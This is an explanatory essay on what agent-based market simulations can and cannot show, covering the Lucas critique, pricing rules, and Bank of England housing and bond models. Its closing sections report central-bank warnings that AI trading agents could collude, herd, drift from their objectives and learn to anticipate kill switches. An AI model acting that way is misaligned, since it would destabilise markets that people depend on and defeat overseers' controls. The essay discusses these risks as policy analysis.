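In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This objection, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any simulation in which traders keep their old habits under a new rule.

In Aldridge's model of traders who ride a herd, the effect of a higher fee depends on whether the traders can adapt. If the exchange raises the fee from 0.15% to 0.22%, traders who can adapt all stop riding, and the average run of falling prices shortens from 3.59 rounds to 2.62. If the simulated traders cannot change their behaviour, the runs stay just as long and the fee only costs the riders money, so the simulation shows none of the fee's benefit.

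Adaptation can also defeat a policy. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming the fall reached 7%, ending a session that had lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before the market closes. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the rule, but a simulation whose traders had learned before the rule existed would not have included this rush.

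If researchers retrain the agents under the new rule, the result depends on whether the agents continue from their old trading policies or start from scratch. The algorithms that Dou and colleagues trained in noisy markets might keep placing small orders long after the noise had gone, whereas new algorithms would start by trying orders of every size. Continued training better predicts the months after a rule change if firms keep their existing algorithms, and training from scratch is better if firms replace them. Researchers can run both, along with a version that keeps the old trading policies fixed. If the fee reduces crashes in all three, the finding depends much less on how traders adapt.

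### What the simulated market leaves out

Most simulated markets have a fixed set of traders on a single exchange. Suppose trend followers in such a market have a feedback gain of 1.1, so a small price move keeps growing. Arbitrageurs who compare the price with another exchange might offset 0.3 of that, which would lower the gain to 0.8 and make the market stable. But if the same trend followers trade on both exchanges, the two prices move together, the arbitrageurs see no gap, and the gain stays at 1.1. A model with one exchange could therefore be badly wrong or nearly right, depending on who trades on the other exchange.

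High profits in a simulation may be a sign of missing competitors. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated market, the institution profited by repeatedly pushing the price up and selling. A rival that recognized the cycle could sell first and take much of the profit. A researcher should add rivals and check whether such a cycle persists before treating it as a forecast.

A simulation can also mislead if it leaves out interventions. In September 2022, falling prices of UK government bonds forced pension funds with leveraged positions to sell more of them, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. A simulation of the funds alone would predict a deeper fall than the one that happened. A researcher who fitted that simulation to the actual prices would underestimate the funds' feedback, because those prices include the effect of the rescue. Funds may also borrow more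 if they expect another rescue, which is another example of the Lucas critique.

### When the pricing rule decides the answer

A market with the same traders can be stable under one pricing rule and unstable under another. In the Brock–Hommes market with contrarians, when β is 3 and the price is near fundamental value, about 95% of traders are contrarians. If the price is $1 too high, traders forecast on average that it will be $1.43 too low in the next round. After accounting for interest, they want to sell an average of 2.53 shares each.

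Suppose the price starts $1 above fundamental value. Under full market clearing, it falls until purchases equal sales, which happens $1.30 below fundamental value. The gap has grown, so the equilibrium is unstable. If a market maker instead lowers the price by 50 cents for each share that the average trader wants to sell, the price ends only 26 cents below fundamental value, so the equilibrium is stable. If the market maker lowers it by $1 per share, the price ends $1.53 below, and the equilibrium is unstable again. Market clearing is a reasonable description of an opening auction, while an impact function like the market maker's is closer to trading during the day.

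The choice between linear and square-root impact can matter just as much. Suppose an order of one unit moves the price by 1% under either rule, and trend followers buy k units after each 1% rise. The table gives the price rise in each round after an initial rise of 1%.

| Round | Linear, k = 0.5 | Square root, k = 0.5 | Linear, k = 1.5 | Square root, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.71% | 1.50% | 1.22% |
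| 2 | 0.25% | 0.59% | 2.25% | 1.36% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.51% | 7.59% | 1.48% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 0.50% | 57.7% | 1.50% |

With weak trend following, the rise dies out under linear impact but continues at 0.5% a round under square-root impact. With strong trend following, linear impact produces runaway growth, while square-root impact limits the rise to 1.5% a round. Testing only one impact rule could therefore give the wrong answer in either case. The endless 0.5% rise is the least believable result because it depends on applying the square-root law to the market's net flow, where impact appears to be locally linear.

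### What a simulation can still establish

Despite these problems, a simulation can refute a claim that something is impossible, because one valid example is enough. The algorithms of Dou and colleagues earned more than the competitive profit without communicating, so agreement isn't necessary for such profits. Their result doesn't show how often this happens in real markets.

A simulation can also locate a threshold, and a rough estimate may then be enough to show which side of it a market is on. In Lamba's model, even the lowest estimate of herding strength was above the threshold, though the conclusion still depends on the model's other assumptions.

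Policy rankings can be more robust than predictions of stability. In the table above, reducing k from 1.5 to 0.5 makes later price rises smaller under both impact rules, even though the rules lead to different predictions about whether the market is stable. Agreement across models is stronger evidence when they make different assumptions, because models that all leave out arbitrageurs, for example, could all be wrong for the same reason.

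Finally, a model can make predictions that data could refute. Cryptocurrency prices ruled out hourly herding as strong as in Aldridge's example. Policy experiments allow a more demanding test. Between 2016 and 2018, US regulators raised the minimum price step from 1 cent to 5 cents for about 1,200 smaller companies' shares, but not for a comparison group. A modeller could calibrate a simulated market to data from before the change and predict how the two groups would differ. A wrong prediction would count against the model even if it reproduced every stylised fact.

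### Two Bank of England models

Central banks already use agent-based models. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on households, financial institutions, monetary policy and prudential policy, which aims to keep the financial system safe.

In 2016, Rafa Baptista, Doyne Farmer and colleagues published a Bank of England model of the UK housing market. It simulates first-time buyers, homeowners, renters and investors who buy homes to let. In the model, a larger buy-to-let sector amplified the cycle in house prices, and a limit on mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income made the cycle milder.

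The researchers based much of the simulated households' behaviour on surveys and housing data, so the model relies less on fitting prices than most models of share trading do. But Platt's study, which used a UK housing model as its large-scale test, found that calibration methods still needed work. The predicted size of the policy's effect is therefore less certain than its direction. Even the direction could change if investors responded in ways the model does not allow, such as borrowing from lenders the limit does not cover. The Bank had already introduced a limit of this kind in 2014, so the model helped to explain an existing policy rather than prompting it.

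Another Bank of England model from 2016, by Karen Braun-Munzinger, Zijun Liu and Arthur Turrell, simulates corporate bond trading. How far yields overshot after a shock depended mainly on how strongly the market maker moved prices in response to demand and on how active momentum traders were. These two factors are the two parts of the feedback gain, price impact and traders' response to price moves. A model with full market clearing has no market maker, so it could not have tested the effect of price impact. More passive investment lowered volatility on average but made very large moves after a shock more likely, so a regulator who looked only at average volatility would have missed this risk.

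### What Bank of England officials said in 2026

Both of those models describe borrowers and traders who already exist. Few autonomous AI traders exist yet, so there is little behaviour to calibrate a model to. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. Breeden added that the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted away from the original goals or from public policy.

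Breeden cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, which suggests that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though Breeden thinks this could change quickly. Breeden's source on drifting objectives was work by the UK's AI Security Institute on misaligned models. Neither source shows that AI agents have amplified a real price move, and Breeden did not estimate how likely or large such an effect would be.

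In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are looking for more direct evidence using a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. According to the BIS outline, the aims include comparing these agents with rule-based ones, finding out what makes their behaviour similar and testing ways to change it. The project was still under way in June.

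Language models are easier to study in simulation than human traders, because researchers can test the same model that a firm uses in thousands of simulated situations. But the firm's prompts, trading limits and data are usually private, and it may switch to a newer model within months. An experiment that found herding among agents with one set of prompts would show that herding can happen, but not how common it would be among real firms.

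In the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England warned about "deep trading agents", which firms would only partly understand. According to Kitco's *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (2024), he cited academic research on the risk that such agents could collude or fuel instability, and wanted firms to test them extensively against one another. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026, according to Jakubowski, he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. Experiments by Dou and colleagues support the possibility of collusion, but only among simple algorithms that trained together for millions of rounds.

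Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. The same report contains more direct evidence for an older mechanism, hedge funds reducing their leverage. Market intelligence suggested that this had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, but the effects on other markets were limited.

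Breeden also asked whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. In September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). China's experience in 2016 suggests testing any such switch on agents that know about it, since they might learn to sell before it triggers. A test should also include AI market makers, because stopping them too would remove liquidity just when other traders needed it.

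Many traders doubt that these agents will arrive soon. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep people in work for a while, according to St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. Traders have a stake in that forecast, but it fits the review that Breeden cited. Markets could still become more synchronized before any agent places an order. If many firms use the same model for research, their human traders may receive the same advice and act on it at the same time.
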